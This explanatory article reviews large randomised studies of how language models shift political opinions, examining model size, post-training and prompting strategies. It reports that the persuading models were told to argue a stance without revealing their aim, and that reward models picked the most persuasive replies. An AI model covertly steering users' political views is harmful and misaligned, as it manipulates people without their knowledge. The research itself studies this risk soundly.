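# What makes language models persuasive: prompting strategy and model size in large randomised studies

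## How the experiments measure a change of mind

A large language model is a computer program that writes text and can hold a conversation on almost any subject, including politics. To test whether these conversations change people's opinions, researchers run randomised experiments. Some people discuss a political issue with a model instructed to persuade them, others do not, and the researchers compare the two groups' opinions afterwards. Some models persuade better than others, and it is not obvious why. A model may persuade better because it is larger or because of its instructions.

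If persuasiveness depends mainly on model size, the strongest persuaders will belong to the few companies and states that can afford the largest models, whereas a small free model running on a laptop could become a strong persuader too if instructions and targeted training matter more. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues set out to distinguish these possibilities in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), which they describe as the largest investigation of AI persuasion up to that point. In its three experiments, adults in the UK talked about politics with one of 19 language models.

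### What "larger" means

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting model can continue a text but is poor at conversation. Post-training is everything developers do next to shape the model's behaviour, such as training it on examples of good conversations. Anyone using the finished model can steer it further with a prompt, a written instruction that the model receives before the conversation starts. Changing a prompt takes almost no effort and doesn't alter the model itself.

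Hackenburg and colleagues measure size by effective compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOPs) that went into pre-training. For nearly all the open models, their figures match a common rule of thumb: six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token of training text. The smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 0.5 billion parameters and learned from 2.4 trillion tokens, which gives

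$$6 \times (0.5 \times 10^{9}) \times (2.4 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOPs.}$$

Meta's Llama3-405B used about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$, roughly five thousand times as much. Ranking the models by parameters alone would give a different order. Llama3-8B has fewer parameters than Qwen1.5-14B but took about twice the compute, because it was trained on 15 trillion tokens rather than 4 trillion.

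OpenAI and xAI do not publish compute figures for their proprietary models, so the figures used are outside estimates, mostly from the research organisation Epoch AI. The figure for GPT-4.5 is Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 multiplied by ten, based on information from industry insiders. Such estimates can be imprecise. For GPT-4o, the main text gives about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, while the supplement at one point gives $1.5 \times 10^{26}$, about four times as much. An error of this size matters less than it might seem, because the researchers use the logarithm of compute and the models span more than four orders of magnitude. It is still a reason to trust the compute figures more for open models than for proprietary ones.

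### One participant's path

The researchers recruited English-speaking adults in the UK through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. To take part, people had to write a few sentences about the one thing they would change about the world, and GPT-4 graded the answer as coherent or not. For example, a wish for everyone to be poorer would pass, but "i love dogs and cats" would not. Participants also gave their age, education, political party and similar details.

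Each participant then received one political issue at random. The researchers used 707 issues across the study, each worded as a stance, for example that the UK should reach Net Zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They took ten from YouGov polls, choosing ones with moderate public support so that opinions had room to change. Four of the ten lean towards Labour, four towards the Conservatives and two towards neither. They assembled the other 697 from YouGov topics and stances generated by GPT-4o, then filtered the list by hand. They describe the whole set as politically balanced, which slightly overstates the balance, since 49% of the 697 lean Labour and 31% lean Conservative.

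Before any conversation, participants rated on scales from 0 to 100 whether they opposed or supported the policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the second rating, so that 100 always meant full support for the policy, and averaged the three. Participants also explained their reasons in writing.

In the conversation that followed, the model had instructions to argue for the stance, to strengthen the agreement of people who already agreed, and not to reveal that its goal was to persuade. Its prompt also contained either one of eight approaches, such as telling stories or presenting facts, or simply an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Participants had to stay for two turns to earn a fixed fee and could continue for up to ten. The persuasive conversations averaged 7 turns and 9 minutes, so people typically stayed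 well beyond the two turns required for the fee.

Afterwards participants answered the same three items again, wrote down why their rating had or had not moved, and rated the conversation on measures such as enjoyment and how much they had learned. In a debrief, the researchers then told them that an AI model had written the messages, that it had been set up to be persuasive, and that participants could withdraw their answers.

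### The persuasive effect

The study measures the persuasive effect as the difference in mean opinion after treatment between the treated group and a control group, in points on the 0–100 scale. The control group went through the same steps without any political persuasion. Most of its members talked with an AI model about topics such as dogs, office work and iPhones, but in experiment 1 some read a non-political text instead. Subtracting each person's first rating from the second would not be a good measure of persuasion, because people's answers may drift when they are asked the same question twice, and writing out their reasons may itself shift their opinion.

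Here is an invented example with three people in each group:

| Group | Ratings before | Ratings after |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 30, 50, 70 (mean 50) | 45, 58, 77 (mean 60) |
| Control | 32, 50, 68 (mean 50) | 33, 51, 72 (mean 52) |

The treated group rose by 10 points to 60, but the control group rose by 2 points to 52 without any persuasion, so the persuasive effect is 60 − 52 = 8 points. This average does not show that one treated person moved 15 points and another only 7. Real groups rarely start from the same mean, so Hackenburg and colleagues also adjust statistically for each person's initial opinion, which makes the estimate more precise.

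The average effect includes participants who already agreed with the stance and had little room to agree more, which lowers it. In the study, the average condition had a persuasive effect of 9.4 points across all participants and 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed.

Points and per cent are easy to confuse. If a different prompt raises the persuasive effect in the example from 8 points to 10, the gain is 2 points, or 25% of the original 8. The percentage sounds more alarming. The study's abstract gives its headline results in per cent, with post-training raising persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. The 27% corresponds to a little over 2 points on the 0–100 scale. Neither percentage is the share of participants who changed their minds.

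A change of mind measured minutes after a conversation could also fade by the next day. In experiment 1, the researchers went back to participants a month later and compared the immediate and one-month effects among those who had talked with GPT-4o and answered both times. The effect of the first of that experiment's two conversations fell from 8.8 points to 3.2 (36% remained), and the effect of the second fell from 9.0 to 3.8 (42% remained). All the comparisons between models and prompts use the immediate ratings.

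### Three experiments, four datasets

The experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025. Experiment 1 had two conversations per participant, on different issues and with different aims. The first compared many models of different sizes. In the second everyone talked with GPT-4o, mainly so that the researchers could collect conversations from which to train more persuasive models. That is why three experiments yield four datasets:

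| Dataset | Dates | Participants | Issues | Models | What varied at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, first conversation | 4 Dec 2024 – 12 Jan 2025 | 29,560 | 10 | 13, from Qwen1.5-0.5B to GPT-4o | model, prompt, personalization, conversation or static text |
| Experiment 1, second conversation | same | mostly the same people | 697 | GPT-4o | prompt, personalization |
| Experiment 2 | 7 Mar – 10 Apr 2025 | 27,605 | 697 | two Llama models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | model, post-training, prompt, personalization |
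| Experiment 3 | 17 Apr – 9 May 2025 | 19,812 | 697 | two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok-3 | model, post-training, prompt, personalization, conversation or static text |

Personalization means giving the model information about the person it is trying to persuade. In experiment 1 the model received the participant's first rating and written reasons, and later it also received details such as age, party and trust in AI. The static text was a single persuasive message of about 200 words.

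Post-training for persuasion took two forms. In the first, the researchers trained the Llama models further to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from experiment 1. In the second, they used a reward model, a separate model that scores candidate replies by how persuasive they are likely to be. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 candidates (20 in experiment 3), and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. The researchers tested the Llama models with each method alone, with both, and with neither, and the proprietary models with and without the reward model.

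The three sample sizes add up to 76,977, the number in the abstract. This number counts participations, and the same person could take part in more than one experiment. Based on Prolific account numbers, there were 42,357 different people. There were more than 91,000 persuasive conversations because most people in experiment 1 had two.

Many participants in experiments 2 and 3 had already taken part in an earlier experiment and read a debrief about persuasive AI. The two experiments had 47,417 participations between them, but at most 12,797 people can have joined after experiment 1, assuming nobody entered the same experiment twice. Comparisons within an experiment are still fair, because the researchers randomised afresh each time, which should spread returning participants evenly over the conditions. However, their earlier experience could raise or lower the overall level of persuasion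 in the later experiments, which is one reason to be careful when comparing figures from experiments 1 and 3.

### What randomisation can and cannot show

Each participant's model received a randomly chosen prompt. The people whose model was told to use facts were therefore, on average, like the people in every other prompt group, both in measured traits such as age and party and in unmeasured ones such as stubbornness. They had also talked with the same mix of models. If their opinions moved further than those of other groups, by more than chance would explain, the prompt caused the difference. The same reasoning applies to personalization, post-training for persuasion, and conversation versus static text. In experiment 3, for example, a static message by GPT-4.5 moved opinion 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 3.6 points further, a gain of 52%. Because participants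 were randomly assigned to talk or read, this gain can be attributed to the format.

Since the model, prompt and personalization were drawn separately, a single conversation can count towards comparisons of all three. In experiment 1, each prompt was equally likely to be drawn, but the smallest models got few conversations and GPT-4o got many. The estimate for Qwen1.5-0.5B is based on 663 persuasive conversations, compared with 6,686 for GPT-4o, so it is much noisier.

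The effect of model size is harder to isolate. Randomising the model supports a causal claim about swapping one model for another, such as GPT-4o for Qwen1.5-7B. It does not by itself support a claim about size, because a larger model usually differs in other ways too, and differences in post-training are the most troublesome. If a company puts far more effort into post-training its biggest model than its small ones, researchers may attribute the biggest model's persuasiveness to size when post-training caused it. If a company instead post-trains a mid-sized model unusually well, this can hide a real advantage of size.

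To keep post-training constant, Hackenburg and colleagues chat-tuned ten open models from the Qwen1.5 and Llama families themselves. They started from the pre-trained versions and trained each one by the same method on 100,000 ordinary conversations from the public dataset UltraChat. To make the models more compliant, they removed refusals and phrases in which the assistant mentions being an AI. The training did not involve persuasion. Any difference in persuasiveness among the ten models therefore has to come from size or from something else in pre-training.

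The developer post-trained models, which the researchers used as the companies had released them, were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and two Qwen chat models. Their post-training is mostly secret and differs between companies, and even between releases under the same name. Testing them shows how persuasive the leading models of early 2025 were, but reveals little about how model size affects persuasion.

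Qwen1.5-72B appears in both groups, so it shows how much post-training can matter. Its persuasive effect was 6.3 points (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 7.4) after the researchers' chat-tuning. Alibaba's own chat version, with the same number of parameters and the same amount of pre-training, reached 8.7 points (7.6 to 9.8). The intervals do not overlap, and a 2.4-point difference at the same size is large enough to distort any comparison that doesn't hold post-training constant.

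The test with chat-tuned models is clean in this respect but not in every respect. Meta and Alibaba trained on different data, and effective compute reflects how much text a model learned from but not how good the text was. The researchers had also preregistered an analysis that pooled all the models, and added the separate analyses of chat-tuned and developer post-trained models later. This is a mild worry because the reason for separating them is obvious.

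### Dropouts and an unrepresentative sample

Randomisation makes the groups alike at the start, but people who leave midway can undo that. If participants who dislike being lectured quit the persuasive conversations, those who remain will look more persuadable than the original group was. Few people left overall. The dropout rate was 3.5% in the first conversation of experiment 1, 1.7% in the second, 2.7% in experiment 2 and 3.2% in experiment 3. But the rates differed between models. In experiment 1, 10.6% of the people assigned to Qwen1.5-0.5B left, perhaps because it was such a weak conversation partner, compared with 3.1% of the control group. In experiment 2, 4.9% of those assigned to GPT-4.5 left, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Dropout rates for the eight prompts were close enough in every dataset for chance to explain the differences, so dropout is less likely to have biased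 the comparison of prompts than the comparison of models.

To test whether dropouts affected the results, Hackenburg and colleagues filled in each missing rating with the one the same person had given before treatment, which assumes that nobody who left had changed their mind. The estimated effects shrink slightly, from 11.4 points to 10.9 for GPT-4.5 in experiment 2, from 8.4 to 8.2 for GPT-4o in experiment 1, and from 1.2 to 1.1 for Qwen1.5-0.5B. The estimated gain from a tenfold larger chat-tuned model stays at 1.83 points. This check would not detect a backlash, in which the people who left had moved away from the stance. But so few people dropped out that even a fairly strong backlash would change the averages by only a fraction of a point for most models.

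The other weakness is that people who sign up to Prolific are not representative of the UK population. The researchers therefore repeated the main analysis of model size, giving more weight to underrepresented groups so that the sample matched the 2021 census in age, sex and education. The results were substantively the same. This weighting cannot correct for differences in other traits, such as interest in politics or willingness to chat with an AI model for a small fee. Hackenburg and colleagues also point to earlier research in which treatment effects among online crowd-workers correlated strongly with those in nationally representative samples. They infer that the comparisons between models, prompts and training methods probably generalise even if the absolute effect sizes do not, which seems right for survey settings.

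## What a larger model adds

### One message each from 24 models

The first detailed measurements of how persuasiveness grows with model size used single written messages. In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models write 720 persuasive messages on ten US political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 US adults. *PNAS* published the study in 2025 under a different title.

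In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that each new generation of its Claude models wrote more persuasive arguments than the last. They found no significant difference in persuasiveness between arguments by Claude 3 Opus, the company's most capable model at the time, and arguments by people. Successive generations differ in more than size, so this trend is weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

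To isolate the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues took 22 open models, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, from five families (Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama-2, Yi and Falcon). A family is a set of models that one company or research team releases in several sizes, mostly with similar designs and training text. Starting from the pre-trained versions, the researchers trained all 22 on the same 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. They added two commercial models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus, as the companies offered them. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each issue, arguing, for example, that the US should adopt more restrictions at its border or that it should not deny convicted felons the vote.

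Three quarters of the participants read a message written by a language model, 5% read a human-written message that had proved persuasive in earlier research, and 20% read no message. Everyone then answered four questions about the policy on scales from 0 to 100. Unlike in the UK experiments, participants did not rate the policy beforehand, so the researchers could adjust only for party, ideology and political knowledge. This makes the estimate for any single model less precise.

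In a pilot with 2,325 people, the researchers also checked whether the choice of training examples affects persuasiveness. They trained Llama-2-7B on three public datasets and compared the results with Meta's own post-trained version of it. The four versions did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. For a 200-word message, ordinary post-training seems to matter little once a model can follow instructions. In the UK conversations, by contrast, Alibaba's version of Qwen1.5-72B was 2.4 points more persuasive than the researchers' version.

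### Each doubling adds the same amount

A message by a model of average size (37.9 billion parameters) moved opinion by 5.77 points. Larger models did better, and the gain followed the logarithm of the number of parameters. For a smaller model with $N_1$ parameters and a larger one with $N_2$, the fitted curve gives

$$\text{gain} = 1.26 \times \ln\left(\frac{N_2}{N_1}\right) \text{ points,}$$

where ln is the natural logarithm. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.26 runs from 0.65 to 1.87. Only the ratio of the two sizes matters. Doubling the parameters adds about 0.9 points, and a tenfold increase adds about 2.9, whether from 1 to 10 billion or from 10 to 100 billion. The second of those steps takes ten times as many extra parameters as the first and gains no more, which is why the researchers speak of sharply diminishing returns.

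The paper also describes the leading models as barely more persuasive than models ten or more times smaller. The curve alone doesn't support this, since 2.9 points is half of the average effect. The claim depends on comparisons between particular models. For example, Claude-3-Opus and GPT-4-Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B. But Qwen1.5-7B, like every model in the smallest size group, had only a few hundred readers, and a comparison that small can easily miss a real difference of a point or two.

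The curve held up in several checks. Adding quadratic and cubic terms, which would let it bend further, did not improve the fit. The sizes of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus are not public, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each, but assuming more than a trillion made little difference. The result also held after adjusting for model family. The slope varied between issues. Model size increased persuasiveness more on privatising veterans' healthcare, where messages were generally persuasive, than on affirmative action, where they had little effect.

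Messages by the same model also varied in persuasiveness. The standard deviation between individual messages was 3.4 points, compared with about 1 point between models after accounting for size. Persuasion depended more on which of the three messages a participant read than on which of two similarly sized models wrote it.

### Coherent and on topic

To find out why larger models did better, Hackenburg and colleagues scored the messages for length, variety of vocabulary, readability, moral and emotional language, and task completion. Only task completion reliably predicted persuasiveness. A message earned one point for mostly correct spelling, grammar and punctuation, one for keeping to the assigned issue, and one for arguing for the assigned side. The researchers scored 200 messages by hand, found that GPT-4 agreed with them 96% of the time, and had it score the full set.

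Models that averaged two points or less out of three had no estimated persuasive effect, and persuasiveness rose steeply between scores of 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, and when the researchers adjusted for the score, the association between size and persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus already had perfect scores, so if larger models persuade better only because they write coherently and stay on topic, making them larger should add very little. The researchers therefore expect the persuasiveness of single messages to reach a ceiling soon.

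This explanation is convincing for the smallest models, since Pythia-70M often wrote incoherent text about the wrong subject, but it is weaker for the largest. Task completion was not randomly assigned and it rises with model size, so gains that a regression attributes to it can come from other abilities of larger models. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis, and they advise readers to treat its conclusion as tentative. They also point out that larger models may have persuasive abilities that they cannot use in a 200-word message.

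### Talking instead of reading

In the UK experiments, models held conversations with people and could respond to their actual objections. In experiment 1, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a static message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved it 2.94 points further (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 4.43). In experiment 3, the gap between conversation and static message for GPT-4.5 was 3.60 points (2.55 to 4.65).

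Conversations may persuade more than 200-word messages partly because they contain more text. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while most people can read 200 words in about a minute. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the back-and-forth from the benefit of more argument.

The conversation's advantage over the message also seems to have been short-lived. Among participants in experiment 1 who answered again a month later, the conversation still had an effect of 3.2 points and the message 3.0 points. The conversation's effect had fallen by 2.84 points more than the message's (0.47 to 5.21), which is nearly all of its initial lead. The one-month estimates are imprecise, so a lasting gap of a point or more remains possible. Because this follow-up analysis covers only GPT-4o, it doesn't show whether larger models keep their advantage over smaller ones.

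### The curve for conversations

To measure the effect of size in conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues first estimated the persuasive effect of each model against the control group of the same experiment. They left out every version with post-training for persuasion. This gave 22 estimates for 17 models, because some models appeared in more than one experiment. They then fitted a line through the estimates, giving precise ones more weight and allowing the overall level to differ between experiments. For experiment 1 the line is

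$$\text{persuasive effect} = 1.39 + 1.59 \times \log_{10} C,$$

where $C$ is effective compute in units of $10^{21}$ FLOPs. This is the unit in the study's own list of models, and with it the line comes close to the measured effects. For experiment 2 the line is 0.14 points lower, and for experiment 3 it is 0.94 points higher.

Qwen1.5-7B, for example, has a compute of 168 units, whose logarithm is about 2.23. The line predicts 1.39 + 1.59 × 2.23 ≈ 4.9 points, and the measured effect was 5.4. For GPT-4o, with about 38,100 units, the line predicts 8.7 points, and the measured effect was 8.4.

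A tenfold increase in compute raises the logarithm by 1, so it always adds 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The horizontal axis of a logarithmic graph shows multiples of compute, so a straight line means that each additional unit of compute adds less than the one before. A developer needs about 65 additional units to gain 1.59 points over Qwen1.5-0.5B, and about 1.9 million to gain the same amount over GPT-4.5. In general, one more unit adds about $0.69/C$ points, so the gain halves every time compute doubles. If the line flattened, that would be a further slowdown beyond these diminishing returns.

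For the ten chat-tuned models, which all had identical post-training, the gain per tenfold increase was 1.83 points (interval 1.42 to 2.25). For the seven models post-trained by their developers, it was 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85).

The table shows a selection of the models. The supplement labels the Llama models in both experiments Llama3.1.

| Experiment | Model | Post-training by | Compute ($10^{21}$ FLOPs) | Persuasive effect (95% confidence interval) |
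|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen1.5-0.5B | the researchers | 7.2 | 1.24 (−0.02 to 2.51) |
| 1 | Qwen1.5-7B | the researchers | 168 | 5.44 (4.45 to 6.42) |
| 1 | Llama3-8B | the researchers | 720 | 5.24 (4.20 to 6.29) |
| 1 | Qwen1.5-32B | the researchers | 768 | 7.35 (6.28 to 8.42) |
| 1 | Llama3-70B | the researchers | 6,300 | 7.95 (6.80 to 9.10) |
| 1 | Llama3-405B | the researchers | 36,450 | 8.70 (8.09 to 9.31) |
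| 1 | GPT-4o (August 2024) | OpenAI | ≈38,100 | 8.43 (7.93 to 8.93) |
| 2 | GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | ≈2,578 | 8.45 (7.24 to 9.67) |
| 2 | GPT-4o (August 2024) | OpenAI | ≈38,100 | 8.45 (7.20 to 9.69) |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | ≈210,000 | 11.42 (10.07 to 12.76) |
| 3 | GPT-4o (August 2024) | OpenAI | ≈38,100 | 8.62 (7.81 to 9.43) |
| 3 | GPT-4o (March 2025) | OpenAI | ≈38,100 | 11.80 (10.96 to 12.63) |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | ≈210,000 | 10.50 (9.66 to 11.35) |
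| 3 | Grok-3 | xAI | ≈464,000 | 9.05 (7.90 to 10.19) |

The smallest model may not have been persuasive, since the interval around its estimated effect includes zero. The largest chat-tuned model, Llama3-405B, was about as persuasive as GPT-4o at roughly the same compute, although it had only the researchers' basic chat-tuning.

Models with similar compute can still differ in persuasiveness. Qwen1.5-32B was 2.1 points more persuasive than Llama3-8B, with almost the same compute but four times the parameters. Llama3-8B also did no better than Qwen1.5-7B, despite more than four times the compute. In the single-message study, the number of parameters predicted persuasiveness far better than the amount of training text. But more text may also help. Llama3-70B, which was trained on five times as much text as Qwen1.5-72B, was 1.7 points more persuasive with almost the same number of parameters.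 The two families differ in other ways too, so a few pairs can't settle whether parameters or training text matters more.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that conversations may benefit more from scale than single messages do. The gains are hard to compare because the earlier study, on messages, measured scale in parameters rather than compute. If a model has ten times the parameters but trains on the same text, its compute also grows tenfold, and messages gain 2.9 points per tenfold increase in compute, more than the 1.83 for conversations with chat-tuned models. If the text grows tenfold as well, compute grows a hundredfold, and messages gain only about 1.5 points per tenfold increase in compute. The earlier study's curve is also steeper because it included models too small to write a coherent argument.

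### A line or a curve?

Among the chat-tuned models, persuasiveness increased more with size among the smaller models than among the larger ones. From Qwen1.5-0.5B to Qwen1.5-7B, compute grows 23-fold (about 1.37 tenfold steps) and the persuasive effect rises by 4.2 points, or about 3.1 points per tenfold increase. From Llama3-70B to Llama3-405B, compute grows about sixfold (0.76 steps) and the effect rises by 0.75 points, or about 1.0 per tenfold increase.

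The slowdown also appears within the Llama family, whose three sizes in experiment 1 were trained on the same amount of text. The step from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 2.9 points per tenfold increase in compute, while the step from 70 to 405 billion added 1.0. The uncertainty is large. For the second step, the data are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 2.7 points per tenfold increase, a range that includes the straight line's 1.83. The lead of Llama 405B over 8B also varied between experiments, from 3.5 points in experiment 1 to 2.2 in experiment 2.

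Hackenburg and colleagues formally compared the straight line with a generalised additive model, a type of curve that can bend to follow the data. A flexible curve always fits the existing data at least as well, so they judged both by prediction. They left out one estimate at a time, fitted both to the rest, and scored how much probability each assigned to the omitted estimate. The scores are on a logarithmic scale, and higher is better.

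For the chat-tuned models, the curve predicted better than the straight line by 2.48 (standard error 1.33). The line predicted better for the developer post-trained models, by 1.21 (standard error 0.46). It was also ahead by 0.51 for all models together, but the standard error of 2.54 makes this effectively a tie. The researchers kept the straight line in all three cases because the curve never predicted significantly better.

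That rule is sensible for choosing a simple summary, but it does not establish that the relationship is straight. The test for chat-tuned models had only 12 estimates, so it would probably miss a moderate bend. Even so, the curve led the line by almost 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of about 2, and this is the one group where differences in post-training cannot distort the result. The line did better among the developer post-trained models, but that carries less weight because their results are hardly related to size. The evidence leans towards flattening among the chat-tuned models without proving it. The shape matters most for predictions about models larger than any the researchers tested.

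### Why the companies' models don't line up

The slope for developer post-trained models is nearly flat, but size may still matter for them, because the interval includes both no effect and a gain as large as the one for chat-tuned models. In a joint analysis, the developer slope was 1.39 points per tenfold increase in compute lower than the chat-tuned slope (0.11 to 2.72), a barely significant difference. The developer slope comes from ten estimates for seven models, whose compute spans a factor of about 360, compared with more than 5,000 for the chat-tuned models. Over a range that narrow, one unusually persuasive or unpersuasive model can noticeably change the slope.

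In experiment 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had exactly the same effect, 8.45 points, although GPT-4o has an estimated 15 times the compute and the trend across all models would put it 1.9 points ahead. GPT-4.5, with 5.5 times the compute of GPT-4o, was 3 points more persuasive than either. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, the gain was about 1.6 points per tenfold increase in compute, almost exactly the slope for all models, but a study of only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o would have found no benefit from size.

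Post-training is the most likely reason for such jumps. In experiment 3, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than both GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are thought to be much larger. The joint analysis also suggests that the companies' post-training helped their smaller models more. The estimated advantage of developer post-trained models over chat-tuned ones is about 2.2 points at the compute of Qwen1.5-72B, but only about 0.2 points at the compute of GPT-4o. If post-training does help smaller models more, the trend line through the developers' models will understate the true effect of size. The data cannot rule out the alternative that size matters less after thorough post-training.

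Random errors in the compute figures can also flatten the line, because they mix up models of different true size and tend to shrink the estimated slope towards zero. The study gives two compute figures for GPT-4o, one four times the other. On the line for all models, that gap corresponds to about 1 point, roughly the size of many of the differences in the table. This problem hardly affects the chat-tuned models.

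The slope of 1.59 for all models is less reliable at its upper end. Below about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, the models differ mainly in size, and the seven smallest are all chat-tuned. Every estimate above that point comes from GPT-4.5 or Grok-3, whose post-training is secret and whose compute is estimated. Grok-3, the larger of the two by estimated compute, was 2.3 points less persuasive than the fitted line predicts.

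### Ten or a hundred times larger

Hackenburg and colleagues nevertheless use the line to predict how persuasive larger models would be. From a baseline of 10.6 points for the frontier models of early 2025, they predict that ten times the compute would add 1.59 points, for a total of about 12.2, and that a hundred times would add 3.19, for a total of about 13.8. OpenAI's two versions of GPT-4o, which have the same estimated size, already differed by 3.5 points, more than the hundredfold increase would add. Replacing a static message with a conversation also adds about as much as the hundredfold increase would.

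Given the statistical uncertainty in the slope, the tenfold increase would add about 1.1 to 2.1 points and the hundredfold increase about 2.1 to 4.3. These figures assume that the line stays straight, so they are better read as an extension of the trend than as a forecast. A hundredfold increase would add about 2 points if gains continued at the rate between Llama3-70B and Llama3-405B, and about 0.6 at the slope for the developer post-trained models. The best-controlled evidence comes from the chat-tuned models, and a model with ten times the estimated compute of Grok-3 would be more than a hundred times larger than the largest of them.

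Across the range of models tested, size made a bigger difference than anything else in the study. Llama3-405B's persuasive effect was 7.5 points larger than Qwen1.5-0.5B's, while the best prompt beat the basic one by a little over 2 points. Most of the gain from size comes well before the largest models. Qwen1.5-32B, with about a fiftieth of the compute of Llama3-405B, had an effect of 7.35 points, or 84% of the larger model's. Moving to a larger model therefore adds little only for someone who starts near the frontier.

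### Models released since May 2025

Two large experiments published in 2026 used newer models, which could show whether the trend continues. The first, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), recruited 19,145 participants in the US and tested seven models on two issues, a higher minimum wage and lower college fees for undocumented immigrants. In November 2025, the researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4, each arguing against the participant's existing view.

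The main outcome is the share of people who take a given side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted this share by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. These averages have wide margins of error because the effects varied between issues and between the two sides. On the minimum wage alone, where the estimates are tighter, Claude's lead over Grok was 6.0 percentage points, about three standard errors. These numbers are not directly comparable with the smaller ones in the UK study, which averaged positions on a 0–100 scale. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 adds 10 points to their group's total on that scale, but changes from a no to a yes in a count of supporters.

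Chen and colleagues conclude, partly from a comparison with political advertising, that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. In their first experiment, in August 2025, four chatbots shifted views on immigration by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. An earlier study in a similar setting, by some of the same researchers, had found no significant difference between Claude 3.5 and human-made persuasion.

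Grok 4 was tested in both experiments, so it provides a rough baseline for comparing the other models. On the minimum wage, GPT-4.1 was 1.0 percentage point behind Grok 4 in August, and GPT-5 was 3.8 points ahead of it in November. Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from 3.2 points with Sonnet 4 to 6.0 points with Sonnet 4.5. This fits the idea that newer models persuade better, but the comparison is loose because the models argued only against the higher minimum wage in the first experiment and argued both sides in the second. It also doesn't show how much of any improvement came from size. Grok 4 ranked low, and Grok-3 had a middling effect in the UK study despite having the highest estimated compute. Both results suggest that the developer can matter as much as scale.

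The second experiment is closer to the UK study in design. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) again measured opinions in the UK on a 0–100 scale, against a control group that had a non-political conversation. The models included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their average effect was 13.9 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 consistently performed best. Human persuaders did worse, including elite competitive debaters, whose effect was 8.3 points in the first of the four experiments. In the single-message study, by contrast, none of the 24 models significantly outperformed the human-written messages.

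The 13.9 points are 3.3 above the earlier study's frontier baseline of 10.6. If size alone had caused the increase, the earlier curve would imply roughly 120 times the compute, but the experiments differ in ways that could easily produce several points on their own. All the persuading models in 2026 were instructed to use information, the most effective strategy in the earlier study, whereas the 10.6 figure averages over eight approaches. The debaters had also chosen the issues they expected to argue most persuasively, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The 13.9-point average also includes the older GPT-4o.

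The effects of these newer models also faded. Five to ten months later, participants who had talked with an AI model differed from the control group by 1.9 points, down from 12.9 immediately after the conversation. The researchers could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders.

Neither experiment can test whether models released since May 2025 fit the line. Chen and colleagues use a different outcome, and the main estimate in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues pools models of unknown size under different conditions. Neither team held post-training constant, so even with reliable compute figures, the results for these models would be hard to interpret for the same reason as those for GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. A proper test would need a recent family of open models in several sizes, all with the same post-training and tested with the same issues and prompts as in the original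 experiments.

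## What the prompt adds

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the prompt as well as the model. In the UK study, nearly every persuading model received the same task, followed by one of eight texts, chosen at random, on how to carry it out. Only the Llama models trained to imitate persuasive conversations received no such text. The same eight texts appear in all four datasets, so the comparison uses about 79,000 conversations, roughly 10,000 for each prompt. The effects of the prompts are therefore estimated much more precisely than the effect of model size.

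### The eight prompts

Every prompt except the basic one describes the model as a canvasser with a particular speciality and explains how such a canvasser works. Most of the specialities come from research on how people persuade each other.

- With the information prompt, the model leads with data, research findings and expert opinion, and focuses on "NEW information that they are unlikely to be aware of". It corrects misconceptions and builds a logical case instead of appealing to emotion. One source for this approach is the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory in which people who think carefully about an issue respond to the substance of the arguments. Another is the political scientist Alexander Coppock's work on how new information moves people in the same direction, largely regardless of what they believed before.
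- With the deep canvassing prompt, the model starts with open questions and repeats the answers back ("What I hear you saying is..."). Only once it understands the person's view does it bring in evidence or anecdotes. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied this kind of conversation in a 2016 field experiment, in which canvassers went door to door to reduce prejudice against transgender people.
- With the storytelling prompt, the model opens with a short, emotional story about one person and invites the user to share a similar experience. The theory is that people who become absorbed in a story are less inclined to argue with its message.
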